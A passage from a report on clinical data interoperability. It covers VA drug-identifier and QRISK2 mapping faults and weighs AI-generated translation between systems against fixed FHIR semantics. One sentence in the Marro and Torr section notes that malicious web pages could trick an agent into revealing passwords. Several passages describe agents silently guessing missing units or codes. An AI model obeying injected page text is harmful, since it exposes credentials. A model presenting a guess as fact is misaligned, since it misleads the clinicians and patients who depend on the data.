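5. Repeat with the two drugs' roles reversed.

The second step is essential because the fault occurred only when the pharmacy processed a prescription together with another, so an end-to-end test with a single prescription would have passed. Testers need to look at the receiving screen and use test data that resembles ordinary use. Most people who get drugs by mail presumably take more than one, but a tester who wanted a simple case could easily have used only one.

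Later tests did stop one faulty release. A feature to keep prescriptions consistent between the new EHR and its pharmacy software went live in April 2023, but VA withdrew it immediately because dosage instructions were getting lost, according to the subcommittee's chairman. When Oracle tried to release it again in February 2024, the feature failed a final check and VA left it switched off.

### What has happened since

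VA accepted all nine of the inspectors' recommendations. Four dealt directly with the repository and called on VA to correct the data, review patients for harm, notify them of the risk, and make sure clinicians at older sites knew about the necessary precautions. The other five concerned pharmacy staffing, usability and the accuracy of medication information in the new EHR. None specifically called for interface tests at the receiving end, even though the lack of such a test had allowed the fault to persist for more than two years.

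VA OIG has since closed all nine recommendations as implemented. The recommendation to notify patients closed first, in November 2024, and the last closed in August 2025. The recommendation to review patients for harm closed in May 2025, but the office's status list doesn't include the review's findings, so the number of patients harmed by the wrong identifiers remains unclear.

VA halted the rollout of the new EHR in April 2023, except at one hospital it shares with the Department of Defense. According to the news site MeriTalk, VA scheduled the restart for April 2026, beginning with four sites in Michigan. A VA bulletin, *The RoundUP*, reported after the Michigan launch that the changeover had involved 449 interfaces, 12 of them new. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that VA plans to have the new EHR at about 170 sites by 2031.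 Until then, VA will run both EHRs, and patients who move between sites will depend on the connections between the two systems.

In August 2026 Baumgartner (2026), a member of Congress, welcomed the program's progress but asked the VA secretary for a timeline for seven recommendations still open from three other audits, one of which covered the import of records from outside providers. *VA physicians’ and dentists’ association urges pause in new health record system* (Graham, 2026) reports that by early November the association had called for a pause in the rollout and for independent safety reviews. VA still plans to double the pace of the rollout in 2027, according to *VA raised Oracle’s contract cap to $27B* (Oliverio, 2026).

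### A heart-risk score with the wrong inputs

A mapping fault affected a risk calculator used in English general practice. QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years, and general practitioners (GPs) use the result to decide on treatments such as statins. The company TPP added a QRISK2 calculator supplied by another firm, ClinRisk, to SystmOne, its record system for GPs. The calculator used Read 2 clinical codes, while SystmOne used CTV3 codes. TPP found that some codes had been missing from the calculator before it was added, and that the mapping from Read 2 to CTV3 introduced more errors, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016).

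TPP identified the problem in April 2016, but it could affect scores as far back as 2009. The company estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were involved, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. Some scores were slightly too high and others slightly too low. TPP expected only a "handful" of patients to have crossed a treatment threshold because of the error, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) judged the risk to patients to be low.

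The formula was sound. A letter to GPs, published in Pulse magazine, explained that scores could be wrong when SystmOne filled in the calculator from the patient's record or used the scores to search for patients. If a GP cleared the form and typed in the same facts, the mapping error did not affect the result. GPs had little reason to suspect a fault in daily use, because a risk of 12% looks as reasonable as one of 14%. Comparing the two methods for a few dozen varied patients would probably have exposed it years earlier.

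English practices had another coding dispute when they moved to SNOMED CT. GPs complained that a coding update had wrongly recorded some patients as having cancer, according to Pulse. Practices on SystmOne were unaffected because its supplier, TPP, was still using an earlier version of the rules. The same entry could therefore put a patient on the cancer register in one practice and not in another. NHS Digital, the national body responsible for health data, maintained its position, so part of the disagreement seems to have been over what should count as cancer.

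### Laboratory codes that nearly match

Mistakes with laboratory tests can be subtler, because LOINC has separate codes for tests that clinicians call by the same name. The code in the earlier sodium example, 2951-2, is for sodium in serum or plasma, the liquid part of blood. Sodium in whole blood is 2947-0, and sodium in urine is 2955-3. Each laboratory has to match its own test names to LOINC codes, and the name "sodium" alone is not enough to choose the right one.

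Suppose two laboratories both measure sodium in serum, but the first labels the result 2951-2 and the second labels it 2947-0. A program that searches for 2951-2 will find only the first laboratory's results and may conclude that nobody has tested the patient recently. If a laboratory picks the urine code by mistake, the result will go into the wrong series. A range check may not catch this, since 142 millimoles per litre is normal for serum and possible for urine, and the unit is the same for both. A reviewer would need to know which specimen the laboratory tested.

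### A button marked "complete"

People can also misread what an operation does. In the software at the VA site in Columbus, a button labelled "complete" made a medication order inactive without notifying the prescriber. Nurses reviewing patients' medication lists thought it meant that they had finished the review. By the time staff recognized the problem in January 2023, nurses had unintentionally cancelled more than 1,000 orders for nearly 550 patients, including drugs for long-term conditions.

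The site retrained its nurses and asked for the button to be disabled for them. It was still active in August 2023 because VA first had to test whether removing it would disrupt other work. This error arose because many nurses read the same word and made the same reasonable guess about its effect, whereas the wrong drug identifiers came from a mapping.

### What carries over to agents

An agent that reads an older system depends on the same codes as everyone else. An agent connected to VistA in 2022 would have used the same wrong identifiers as the clinicians, and "no interactions found" would have looked just as reassuring even if the patient's list was wrong. An agent can also introduce an error by choosing the wrong code from a list of similar ones.

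The lesson about testing applies to agents too. In the potassium example, the agent's log shows a dose of 40 and a reply that the order was accepted. A tester who checks only the log will miss the error. To find it, the tester has to open the order in the pharmacy system, where the dose is 40 mg, and compare it with the physician's instruction.

Agents' errors are likely to be harder to diagnose and repair because they may vary from one run to the next. VA's staff found the cause within a day from a single false warning, and they could narrow down the affected records by date and pharmacy. To correct an agent's errors, staff would need a log of every call it made and would have to compare each call with what the older system stored.

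One advantage of variation is that scattered mistakes are less likely to affect 120,000 patients in the same way. But the nurses in Columbus were free to interpret the screen for themselves, and they still made the same mistake repeatedly because they all read the same misleading label. Agents that read the same tool description could do the same. If they misread it in only some runs, the errors could be numerous but irregular.

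## The case for letting the model translate between systems

The wrong drug identifiers at VA and the wrong risk scores in English practices came from conventional software that followed rules engineers had set in advance. Some researchers and companies would rather have a language model do the translating, because it can draw on context that fixed rules leave out. Marro and Torr make the most general case in a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. Their goal is "universal interoperability", in which any two digital services can exchange data and use each other's functions through adapters that a model produces on demand. They write mainly about commercial platforms that lock customers in, but they expect organizations with older systems and small IT budgets to benefit too.

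### The cost of mapping by hand

Conventional connections need a converter for each pair of systems, and usually one in each direction. Ten systems that all exchange data need 90 converters (10 × 9), and an eleventh adds 20 more. Falcão, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLM-based interoperability* that somebody has to work out what the data mean on both sides before writing a converter. They cite digital health research that attributes poor interoperability more to the expense of this work than to inadequate standards. Marro and Torr add that many connections never get built because they would cost more than they are worth to the business.

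In theory, a shared standard should take much less work, because ten systems that each convert their data to and from one common format need only 20 converters. But hospitals that share HL7 version 2 still write their mappings site by site, partly because most of its fields are optional, as the software company Onix-Systems explains. Moving to a newer standard also requires this kind of mapping. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Standardizing Clinical Data Using Health Level Seven* (Riquelme-Tornel, Costa del Amo and Martínez-Costa, 2026) identifies the cost of mapping data from legacy systems as a barrier to adoption.

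Proponents also doubt that better standards will arrive soon. *Autonomous Interoperability* (2026), from the German software engineering institute Fraunhofer IESE, calls standardization "a far-off dream" because every organization arranges its data in its own way. In *Systems design 3* (2025), apenwarr, the head of the networking company Tailscale, looks back at XML, a notation for structured documents on which companies spent billions in the 2000s. The essay calls XML's schemas for validating documents a farce, though the spending did get companies to publish data that programs could read. It describes agreeing on notation as the first 10% of the problem and meaning as the last 90%.

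### Meaning in documents and on screens

Much of the information that a fixed interface lacks exists in writing. A pharmacy program that acts only on structured fields ignores a note to stop the 3 mg warfarin tablets, but a model can read it. A model can also compare parts of a message that conventional software treats separately. At VA, a model that read both a drug's name and its identifier might have noticed that they didn't match.

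The same applies to instructions for using a system. Marro and Torr cite Gorilla, a research system that looks up current documentation and writes calls to hundreds of APIs. Where software has no interface for programs, an agent can operate its screens. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, the best agents' success rate rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78.24%. An agent could then use an older hospital system that has only a screen, whether or not the supplier cooperated. However, the nurses in Columbus could operate their screen and still misunderstood the "complete" button.

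### The risks Marro and Torr accept

Besides silent data corruption, Marro and Torr expect people to become worse at intervening. They cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that people who only monitor an automated process are less able to step in when it fails unexpectedly. Malicious web pages could trick an agent into revealing passwords. Every prompt and parsing rule would need maintenance like the rest of the software, and an update to the model or a connected service could cause a chain of failures. Customers who left one platform might become tied to the supplier of their agents instead.

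They propose several remedies:

- Service owners would add plain-language notes on the rules that a human developer is supposed to know already, or provide a model that answers agents' questions about the interface.
- Each agent would carry a signed document listing what it may do. A checker would compare every action with that document, and another program would halt or reverse anything that broke the rules.
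- Providers would publish changes to their interfaces in a form that programs can read, and every generated connector would carry a version and a record of how it was made.

The plain-language notes would probably help most with a semantic mismatch. The permission check would let an agent that is allowed to order potassium chloride order 40 mg. A note that the ordering tool treats every dose as milligrams could have prevented the mistake. But somebody has to discover that default and write it down, which is part of the work the model was supposed to save. Marro and Torr accept a compromise of this kind. In reply to researchers who prefer formally verified vocabularies, they suggest using established ones where feasible and letting models fill the gaps.

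### Convert each message, or write a converter

A model can translate in two quite different ways, and Fraunhofer IESE has built both into GRAIN (Generative AI for Interoperability), a set of technologies it has been developing since 2024. In direct conversion, the model handles every message itself:

1. A message arrives in a format that the receiving service does not recognize.
2. GRAIN builds a prompt from the message and a schema or example of the format the service needs.
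3. The model returns the data in that format.
4. GRAIN checks that the result is syntactically valid, and tries again if it is not.

Falcão and colleagues illustrate this with an XML record that contains the name "Alice J. Smith" and a London address. The receiving service requires a first name and a family name in JSON, and the model returns "Alice" and "Smith" without anyone having to write a rule for splitting names. The model drops the middle initial and the address because the target format has no fields for them.

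With a generated converter, the model writes a program and then drops out:

1. GRAIN gives the model sample data, the target format and instructions to write code that converts one into the other.
2. The model returns a program, which GRAIN installs in a separate environment and runs.
3. If the program fails, GRAIN asks the model for an improved version.
4. Once it works, the program converts all further messages without the model.

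When traffic is heavy, direct conversion takes far more model calls and time than a generated converter. *SAGAI-MID* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) implements both designs in software that sits between two services and converts their requests. Direct conversion took two model calls per message, or one if the software had saved an earlier mapping of the fields. A generated converter took three calls at the start and none afterwards. In the tests, which ran without saved mappings, the fastest model averaged 9.2 seconds per direct conversion. At that speed, a laboratory that sent 10,000 results a day would need almost 26 hours to convert them one after another. A finished converter takes less than a millisecond per result, or under ten seconds for the whole day's results.

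| | Direct conversion | Generated converter |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls for 10,000 messages | About 10,000 with a saved mapping | 3 |
| Same message sent twice | Result may differ | Same result |
| What an engineer can review | Individual messages and their conversions | One program |
| New field or free-text note | Model may make use of it | Program ignores it until the model writes a new version |
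| Wrong assumption about a unit | May affect only some messages | Affects every message that the rule covers |

A converter is also easier to inspect. In the potassium example, it would contain a line that sets the unit to milligrams, and a pharmacist who saw that line could object before the first order went out. With direct conversion, a reviewer would have to find the assumption in the converted orders. The test that GRAIN runs on a new converter does not replace this review, because a program that turns 40 mEq into 40 mg runs without errors and produces valid output.

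Falcão and colleagues compared the designs by converting 222 real farm-field boundaries from a format based on that of the tractor maker John Deere into GeoJSON, an open format for maps. When the task involved no unit conversion, the best model converted at least 99% of records correctly by the direct method, against 89% to 93% with generated converters. When the task also required converting hectares to acres, every model failed on every record by the direct method, while the best model's converters got 75% right.

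That score of zero probably exaggerates the danger. In a first attempt, many of the rejected answers differed from the expected ones only in the last decimal places. The team regenerated the data and ran the test again, but the scoring apparently still required an exact match, even though a difference in the tenth decimal place of an acre makes no practical difference to a farmer. The paper's printed example also contains a wrong value that looks plausible. It gives a field's area as 0.0922 hectares and the expected answer as 0.2479 acres, when the correct figure is about 0.228. The example may date from before the data were corrected, and the converters' score of 75% suggests that most of the expected answers were right.

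Larsen and Moghaddam allowed a tolerance of 0.01 and found a much smaller gap. Across ten scenarios and six models, converters succeeded 83% of the time and direct conversion 77%. In the scenario that required converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, direct conversion was slightly ahead, 56% to 50%. Ten scenarios with three runs each provide limited evidence, and newer models have since surpassed all six. The case for generated converters therefore rests more on cost, repeatability and inspection than on accuracy.

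Larsen and Moghaddam recommend starting with direct conversion for a new connection and switching to a converter once the formats have settled. The switch creates a problem for hospitals, because the converter is an ordinary program and can't interpret "stop the 3 mg" any better than the pharmacy's old software could. A system that must both produce repeatable doses and interpret notes would have to keep the model for the free text and use fixed code for the rest.

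### Supporters in health care

Josh Mandel, chief architect for health at Microsoft Research, leads work on standards for data access. In an interview for Healthcare is Hard's *Emerging Technologies (Part 3)*, Mandel nonetheless predicts that language models will dramatically reduce the value of detailed standards for data structure. Attention would then move to who may see which data, and under what conditions. Under Mandel's "language first interoperability", agents from two organizations would settle a task by questioning each other in something like an email thread.

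Orion Health, a health software company, reports that a small group tried a similar idea at an HL7 testing event, but warns that conversation without sound data underneath may amount to "surface-level automation". Another practitioner, quoted by TechMagic, would use ordinary language to find the right data and FHIR to transfer it. HL7 welcomes models, but *Embracing AI as a Force Multiplier for Health Data Standards* (Vreeman, 2026) presents them as an aid to its standards, not a replacement.

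Kevin Hodak, a vice president at Concord Technologies, which sells document-processing software, makes the boldest claim about older message formats. He says that models can translate unstructured data as it stands, so hospitals can skip converting it to HL7, FHIR or CCDA, a format for clinical documents. His remark appears in the American Hospital Association's *Can AI Crack the Interoperability Code?* (2026), which Concord sponsored. The report also cites Concord's small opinion survey, in which 64% of the 73 hospital leaders and other health professionals thought AI could speed up interoperability and 9% did not.

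Others keep the older formats and have the model write the mapping. Taction Software's *LLM-Auto-Generated Mirth Connect Channels* advertises cutting engineering time from eight hours to 90 minutes. Mirth Connect is a widely used interface engine, and a channel is the set of instructions it follows to receive, convert and forward messages. The model drafts a channel from a sample HL7 version 2 message, and the vendor's process then includes code review and a replay of test messages. Engineers remain in charge of the converter, and the proposal is much more modest than Hodak's.

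Laboratories often send local test codes that nobody has yet matched to the LOINC standard. Health Samurai's software for converting HL7 version 2 to FHIR creates a task for an operator for each such code, and reprocesses the message once the operator has chosen a standard code. A model could immediately propose a match from the test's name, specimen and unit. Ozonze, Okonor and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling interoperability across disparate health data sources using Large Language Models*, tested models on the related task of matching fields in four health data formats to FHIR, because manual matching is slow, error-prone and hard to scale. Yoon, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Redefining Health Care Data Interoperability*, go further and see potential for exchanging medical data "without complex standardization for medical terms and data structure".

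### When a fluent translation hides a guess

The main objection is that a model will usually produce an answer even when the information it needs is missing. Conventional software that finds no entry for a local code can stop and put the message in a queue. Given only the name "sodium", a model may well choose the code for serum or plasma, because that is the usual test. That choice will be right most of the time, but when the sample was whole blood, the result will look just as valid, and the person who would have investigated the unmapped code won't be alerted.

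apenwarr concedes the point about reliability and calls language models "the flakiest thing the computer industry has ever produced". The essay nevertheless defends guessing, by appeal to a principle of the early internet known as Postel's law: be strict in what you send and tolerant in what you accept. Web browsers that made sense of faulty pages drove out those that rejected them. But the reader of a web page can often see that something has gone wrong with it, while a nurse looking at an order for 40 mg has no sign that software supplied the unit.

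Larsen and Moghaddam's design is even more tolerant, since it returns some result for every request. If the model's output fails validation and a vote among several attempts also fails, simple rules match fields with similar names. They reason that "a failed transformation is worse than a best-effort one". That may be true of weather data, one of their test cases. With drug orders, a failed transformation is usually better, because a missing order prompts a phone call while a wrong one reaches the patient.

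Marro and Torr reply that such problems call for better engineering and governance, and that agents will connect systems with or without safeguards. Supporters can also argue that a model doesn't have to be perfect to improve on the alternatives. Conventional mappings can be wrong for years before anyone notices, as at VA, and where no interface exists, staff make mistakes retyping faxes. This argument is strong when the right meaning is written somewhere the model can read, as with the drug names at VA. It is much weaker for the dose of 40, because the unit was in neither the message nor the tool's description.

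Human review is the other common answer. Jason Cain, an engineer at WakeMed, a hospital group in North Carolina that can receive more than a million faxes a month, wants AI to summarize them but tells the American Hospital Association that "we still need validation". If checking each fax took 30 seconds, checking a million a month would take about 8,300 hours, the work of about 50 full-time employees. Reviewing only the doubtful ones would take far less time, provided the model can identify which of its translations are guesses.

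## The case for fixing meaning in advance

A model can mark a translation as doubtful only if something shows that information is missing, and nothing did in the potassium example. The staff who knew how the pharmacy system stores doses could have supplied the unit. Many people who write health data standards, and many engineers who build hospital interfaces, therefore want people with that kind of knowledge to define each field, code and operation before an agent sends its first message.

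Proponents of fixing meaning in advance argue that the unit a particular pharmacy system assumes is a fact about that system, so a model can't learn it from medical textbooks. A model that infers the unit for each order could guess wrong each time. Staff can instead establish the unit once, write it down as a rule, and review that rule before any order depends on it.

Ewout Kramer, one of FHIR's original architects, and Ward Weistra of the software company Firely defend this view against the claim that models now read free text well enough to make mapping unnecessary. In *The AI Paradox*, evestel summarizes an interview in which they argue that agents need the "guardrails" of a structured schema to reason reliably, so using more AI requires more structure. Rachel Dunscombe, HL7's chief executive, similarly says in Health Data Management's *Moving down the road to practical uses for interoperability*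 that AI's success increasingly depends on well-structured data. Both HL7 and Firely have an interest in the answer, since HL7 publishes FHIR and Firely's business is built on it.

Srinivas Velamuri writes in HL7 News' *Relevance of HL7 FHIR Standards in the Age of Agentic AI* that a laboratory value of "7.5" means nothing without a unit. A haemoglobin of 7.5 grams per decilitre indicates severe anaemia, but 7.5 millimoles per litre, the unit Dutch hospitals use, equals about 12.1 grams per decilitre, which is close to normal. A well-defined code can still belong to the wrong drug, as VA's identifiers did, so Velamuri's claim that tying each term to a standard code leaves "zero ambiguity" goes too far.

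### Refusing what the receiver does not understand

Interface engineers add a second principle, that a system should stop when it receives something it can't interpret. FHIR applies this to modifier elements, which HL7's *conformance rules* define as elements that a receiver cannot safely ignore because their value may make the rest of the record untrue.

The status of a laboratory result is a modifier. If it is "entered-in-error", no such measurement took place, and a program that reads only the number will treat the test as real. The patient's identity, surprisingly, is not a modifier, because the rule protects receivers only against false conclusions. A program that ignores the identity has a useless result, but its information about the result is still correct.

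| FHIR element | Example value | False conclusion if a program ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Status of a test result | entered-in-error | The measurement took place |
| Verification status of an allergy | refuted | The patient has the allergy |
| Intent of a medication request | proposal | A clinician has ordered the drug |
| Comparator of a quantity | < | A result of "less than 5" is exactly 5 |

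A receiver can conform to the standard without supporting every possible value. For example, it may refuse any result whose status is not "final".

Hospitals and suppliers can also add their own modifiers, called modifier extensions. HL7's *Understanding FHIR Modifier Extensions*, written for people who load FHIR data into a research database, gives the example of an "anti-prescription". The record looks like an active order for oxycodone, an opioid, but an extension turns it into an instruction that the patient must not receive the drug. A program that collects active orders without checking for extensions will record the instruction as an opioid prescription.

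A receiver may respond to a modifier extension in four ways. It can apply the extension's meaning if it knows it, reject the record, show a person the record's readable text without extracting any data, or pass the record to a person for review. If the extension affects only part of the record, the receiver may leave out that part. In HL7's example of a blood pressure reading, the upper figure of 142 is sound but an extension marks the lower figure of 88 as unreliable, so a program can keep the 142 and drop the 88.

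Systems that only store or forward a record unchanged are exempt from these checks, but most agents' tools would not qualify. A tool server that shortens a FHIR record to save prompt space before passing it to a model is selecting data for use elsewhere, which HL7 counts as processing. If the server drops the status field, the model cannot detect that a result was a mistake.

Health Intersections' *#FHIR Implementers Safety Checklist* (2016) recommends adding a line of code for each object to raise an error if an unknown modifier extension is present, and warns developers that they ignore these checks "at other people's peril". Programmers often omit them because they are tedious to write and because early projects connect only a few partners who know each other's systems. Problems arise later, when new partners and requirements are added.

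### Empty fields and deletions

HL7 version 2 has nearly the opposite rule, which is that receivers should ignore any segment, field or repetition they did not expect. The rule is reasonable because it lets a hospital upgrade one system without breaking every older system that receives its messages. The receiver may notify the sender that it ignored something, but it doesn't have to.

Suppose a hospital adds a local segment to its orders that means "give only if the repeat potassium is still low". An HL7 version 2 receiver that doesn't know the segment drops it and processes an unconditional order. If the hospital expressed the same condition as a FHIR modifier extension, a receiver that follows the rules would refuse the order. The refusal might delay treatment, but it would turn a silent failure into an error that the agent or staff can investigate.

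The two standards also treat missing values differently. Version 2 reserves the pair of double quotation marks for deletion, so an omitted value leaves the old one in place. In FHIR, an element must have content if it is present at all, so empty text is invalid, but anything that the sender omits from a PUT normally disappears. An agent that updates a patient's address could therefore affect the telephone number in four different ways:

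| What the agent sends for the telephone number | HL7 version 2 | FHIR, using PUT |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The old number stays | The old number disappears |
| Empty text, which an adapter copies as two quotation marks | The old number disappears | A server that validates the record rejects it |

Restricted access makes the FHIR case worse. An agent that can see only part of a record may edit that part and send it back as though it were the whole record. Under HL7's implementer safety checklist, servers should reject such an update, or accept it only if their implementers have considered how to protect the data the sender could not see.

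Engineers themselves get the version 2 rule wrong. *Standard Query* (Alangar and Buitendijk, 2020) discusses an implementer's question about whether a receiving system may convert blank fields into deletions to clear out old data. Buitendijk answered that it may not, because a blank means only that the message does not contain the data. Health Intersections describes the reverse misuse, in which senders use the quotation marks to mean something about the patient, such as "unknown", and receivers interpret them in many ways.

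FHIR has a better place to record why information is missing. A test result without a value can include a coded reason, such as "not-permitted", "error" or "unknown". For an empty list, a separate field can record whether nobody asked or there is nothing to report. An agent can rely on an empty allergy list marked as having nothing to report, provided that somebody entered the reason correctly.

### Units and mapping tables

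For units, FHIR recommends UCUM, the Unified Code for Units of Measure, which gives each unit a code that programs can compare and convert. A FHIR quantity has separate fields for the number, the human-readable unit and the unit's code. The intended potassium dose would have the number 40, the human-readable unit "mEq" and the code `meq`. The codes are case-sensitive, so `mg` is a milligram and `Mg` is a megagram, or tonne.

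A program that follows UCUM can convert grams to milligrams, but it should not convert `meq` to `mg` without the substance's molar mass. However, UCUM defines one equivalent as one mole, which is right for potassium but not for calcium, whose ions carry two charges. Ten millimoles of calcium are 20 mEq, but a converter that relied on UCUM alone would give 10 mEq.

None of this helps when the unit is absent. The basic FHIR specification makes the unit optional, and the unit isn't a modifier, so a dose of "40" with no unit is valid. Hospitals can fix this with a profile, a set of extra rules for a particular use. A profile for medication orders could require a UCUM code for every dose, and the ordering tool could require the same code as an argument. In the potassium example, the tool call would then have failed until the agent supplied "mEq", and no downstream system would have had to fill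 in a default.

Codes need a different kind of rule, because two code lists often group concepts differently. Amar and colleagues classified the approaches to meaning in 70 studies of FHIR and found that mapping was the most common, accounting for 31 of 126 instances. FHIR's format for mapping tables, ConceptMap, records how each pair of codes is related. The current version can mark the source code as equivalent to, narrower than or broader than the target.

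| Source | Target | Relationship | Result of automatic conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | Type 2 diabetes | Equivalent | Same meaning |
| Type 2 diabetes | Diabetes | Source is narrower | True but less specific |
| Diabetes | Type 2 diabetes | Source is broader | Possibly false, since the patient may have type 1 |

A tool could convert the first two automatically and send the third to a person. If the table paired the codes without stating their relationship, the tool would have no basis for treating them differently. The direction also reverses when data travel back, so a table that is safe for exports can be unsafe for imports.

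Health-RI's *Semantic interoperability*, from a Dutch health data initiative, describes "false agreement", in which two systems use the same word for different things. One may define "man" by chromosomes and another by gender. Health-RI proposes mapping every external term to a shared set of carefully defined meanings and recording whether the term is an exact match, broader or narrower. It acknowledges that this works best for common data such as diagnoses and medications, and that detailed mapping takes substantial expert effort in specialized research fields, where experts still dispute the concepts.

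### A tool interface designed for agents

A FHIR record can define what a dose means, but an agent also needs to know what a tool will do with it. In *Building the Standards Infrastructure for Healthcare AI*, Vreeman (2025) expects health care to need new specifications for the capabilities and expected inputs and outputs of agents' tools, and wants HL7 to explore how MCP could work alongside FHIR for this purpose. *AGENT-O* (2026) proposes machine-readable cards that describe healthcare agents themselves, with terms from existing vocabularies for data use, provenance and FHIR records.

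Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, offer the most detailed design for the tools. They argue that conventional interfaces assume a caller who already knows the exact identifier of a shop, user or category, whereas an agent starts with a description. Their design moves the work of matching descriptions to records from the model into the software behind the tool. An interaction can have up to six phases:

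1. Search: the agent describes what it wants, such as "downtown branch", and the tool returns candidates with relevance scores.
2. Disambiguation: if several candidates remain and none scores high enough, the tool asks the agent to choose.
3. Preview: the tool shows what the action would change, without making the change.
4. Execution: the tool makes the change and records it in a log.
5. Verification: the tool reads the stored record again and compares it with the agent's original intent.
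6. Recovery: after a failure, the tool returns the cause, possible alternatives and a suggested next step.

In a hospital, the preview might show the physician "potassium chloride, 40 mg", and verification could compare the stored order with "40 mEq". Either phase might catch the unit error if the agent's statement of intent still included the unit. The first two phases also need care, because Pan and Hou's algorithm accepts a sole candidate without confirmation, even if its score would be too low for automatic selection from several. If the only potassium entry in a drug list were potassium phosphate, a search for "potassium" would select the wrong salt.

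Every response follows a fixed contract that includes a plain-language summary, references to the records involved, a confidence score, supporting evidence, suggested next actions and an indication of whether the tool needs confirmation. The contract has no required field for a unit of measurement, so the developer of a medical tool would have to add one.

The confidence score combines the tool author's estimate with the tool's record over its last 100 calls:

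confidence = 0.3 × author's estimate + 0.7 × recent success rate

If the author's estimate is 0.9 and 60 of the last 100 calls succeeded, the score is 0.27 + 0.42 = 0.69. The tool asks the agent to clarify when the score is below 0.7, so it would ask here. The score depends on what counts as success. If every call that returns no error counts, a tool that silently stores every dose in milligrams will get a high score.

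Pan and Hou tested the design on 50 tasks in a system for managing work orders across shops. A mid-tier model, MiniMax-M2.7, attempted each task with both the conventional interfaces and the new ones. It had full documentation and worked examples for the conventional interfaces. Two people judged the results and agreed closely.

| | Conventional interface | Agent-First interface |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 32 of 50 (64%) | 44 of 50 (88%) |
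| Errors from invented or wrong identifiers | 14 | 2 |
| Successful recoveries from errors | 2 of 16 | 8 of 11 |
| Tasks that needed human help | 11 | 3 |
| Average time | 3.1 seconds | 4.6 seconds |
| Average text processed | 1,840 tokens | 2,520 tokens |

A gain of 24 percentage points is large, though with 50 tasks the margin of error is roughly 16 points. Identifier errors fell by 12 and completed tasks rose by 12, so better handling of identifiers may explain most of the improvement. The experiment therefore supports the first two phases more than the rest. It did not measure the phases separately or test whether the interface catches a wrong unit.

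The later phases were also rare. Only 13 of the system's 85 tools implemented verification, and 22 standard tools for changing data had neither a preview nor verification. Pan and Hou list ticket creation among those 22, although their case study shows a ticket passing through both phases. They also contradict themselves on token use. Their comparison shows the new design using 680 more tokens per task, while their cost analysis reports 680 fewer. The comparison is more reliable because it reports the averages for the tasks themselves.

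Somebody has to adapt such a contract to each field of work. For example, one safety feature prevents accidental duplicates: a tool that receives the same request twice within 24 hours returns the first result instead of acting again. This is sensible for a repair ticket, but a physician who orders a dose of potassium in the morning may want an identical dose that evening. If the tool identified duplicates by patient, drug and dose, it would return the morning's confirmation to the agent without placing the second order.

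Pan and Hou acknowledge that they tested only one system, and that an organization has to maintain the new interface alongside the one for human users. They found this manageable because the two interfaces shared underlying software. A hospital seldom controls its pharmacy system's internal software, so it would probably have to build the phases into a tool server in front of it. A preview would then show only the tool server's prediction of what the pharmacy system will do.

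### Checks before release

Agreeing on meanings in advance is useful only if somebody tests whether the software follows the agreement. At Health-RI, one person writes a mapping table, a second must review it, and a third publishes it. Old versions stay available so staff can check which mapping applied on a given date. For the potassium tool, such a review would mean that a pharmacist reads the rule "no unit means milligrams" before the tool goes live.

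Conformance tests compare records with the rules of the standard and of any profile. HL7 provides software for these tests but does not require systems to run it in operation. Health Intersections reports that developers at testing events commonly declare their work complete because it runs against a server that doesn't validate anything, and then don't worry that it fails on servers that do. A record can also pass the tests and still contain an error. For example, an order for 40 mg of potassium chloride conforms even if the unit is wrong. HL7 states that conformance does not guarantee patient safety, although it argues that departing from the standard adds risk.

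HL7's safety checklist covers errors of use that a validator can't see. Several apply directly to agents:

- A server may return search results in pages. An agent that reads only the first page may conclude that a patient takes no warfarin when the drug is on the second.
- A server may ignore part of a search request. An agent that asks for active prescriptions could receive old ones too and treat them as current.
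- Dates such as 04/05/2026 mean different days in different countries, so HL7 advises displaying the month by name.

HL7 also asks server developers to include deleted and erroneous records in their test data. A tester could add an anti-prescription and a draft order, have the agent summarize the patient's medications, and see whether the summary lists either drug as current treatment. Such tests must also cover what the receiving system's users see, which nobody checked at VA.

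England requires this kind of preparation through two NHS standards. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT, and DCB0160 applies to the organizations that deploy and use it. Each organization must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with suitable training. The organization identifies hazards, estimates the severity and likelihood of harm, and records the risks and the measures against them in a hazard log. It then writes a clinical safety case, which sets out the argument and evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use. Hospitals need their own safety case because local settings can create hazards that the manufacturer never encountered.

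For the ordering agent, one entry in the hazard log might read as follows:

- Hazard: the pharmacy receives a potassium dose in the wrong unit.
- Cause: the ordering tool has no argument for the unit.
- Possible harm: untreated low potassium, or a fatal overdose.
- Control: the tool requires a unit and refuses an order without one.
- Evidence: staff place test orders in mEq, millimoles and milligrams, then read them in the pharmacy system.

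The last two lines are the most valuable because they commit somebody to a specific measure and test. But a hazard log can contain only hazards people thought of. Predecessors of both standards date from 2009, but the QRISK2 mapping error went unnoticed in English practices until 2016.

Agents also complicate the safety case, since updating the model or changing the prompt can alter what the system does. Supporters of fixed contracts can use this as an argument for them. A tool that rejects doses without units will do so whichever model calls it, so that part of the safety case still holds when the model changes.

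### Local variation and decay

Critics reply that decades of standards have not produced the shared meaning they were meant to provide. HL7 version 2 lets each site define many of its own code tables, including the one for patient locations. Products even differ in how they handle its deletion mark, which is two double quotation marks. The *Specification* from PKB, a supplier of patient-held records, prohibits the mark in mandatory fields and gives it a special role in partial updates. The document system OnBase also accepts two single quotation marks, according to Hyland's *Null Handling for AutoFill Keyword Sets* (2024). A receiver that followed the standard exactly would treat those as text.

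FHIR reduces the variation but does not remove it. HL7 describes the general rules as "fairly loose" and acknowledges that two conforming applications may fail to work together because they use optional features differently. The US government guidance *Understanding AI Standards in Health IT* leaves implementers to decide which records, code lists and operations an agent may use. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026) reports that models that assume an idealized schema struggle with real FHIR data.

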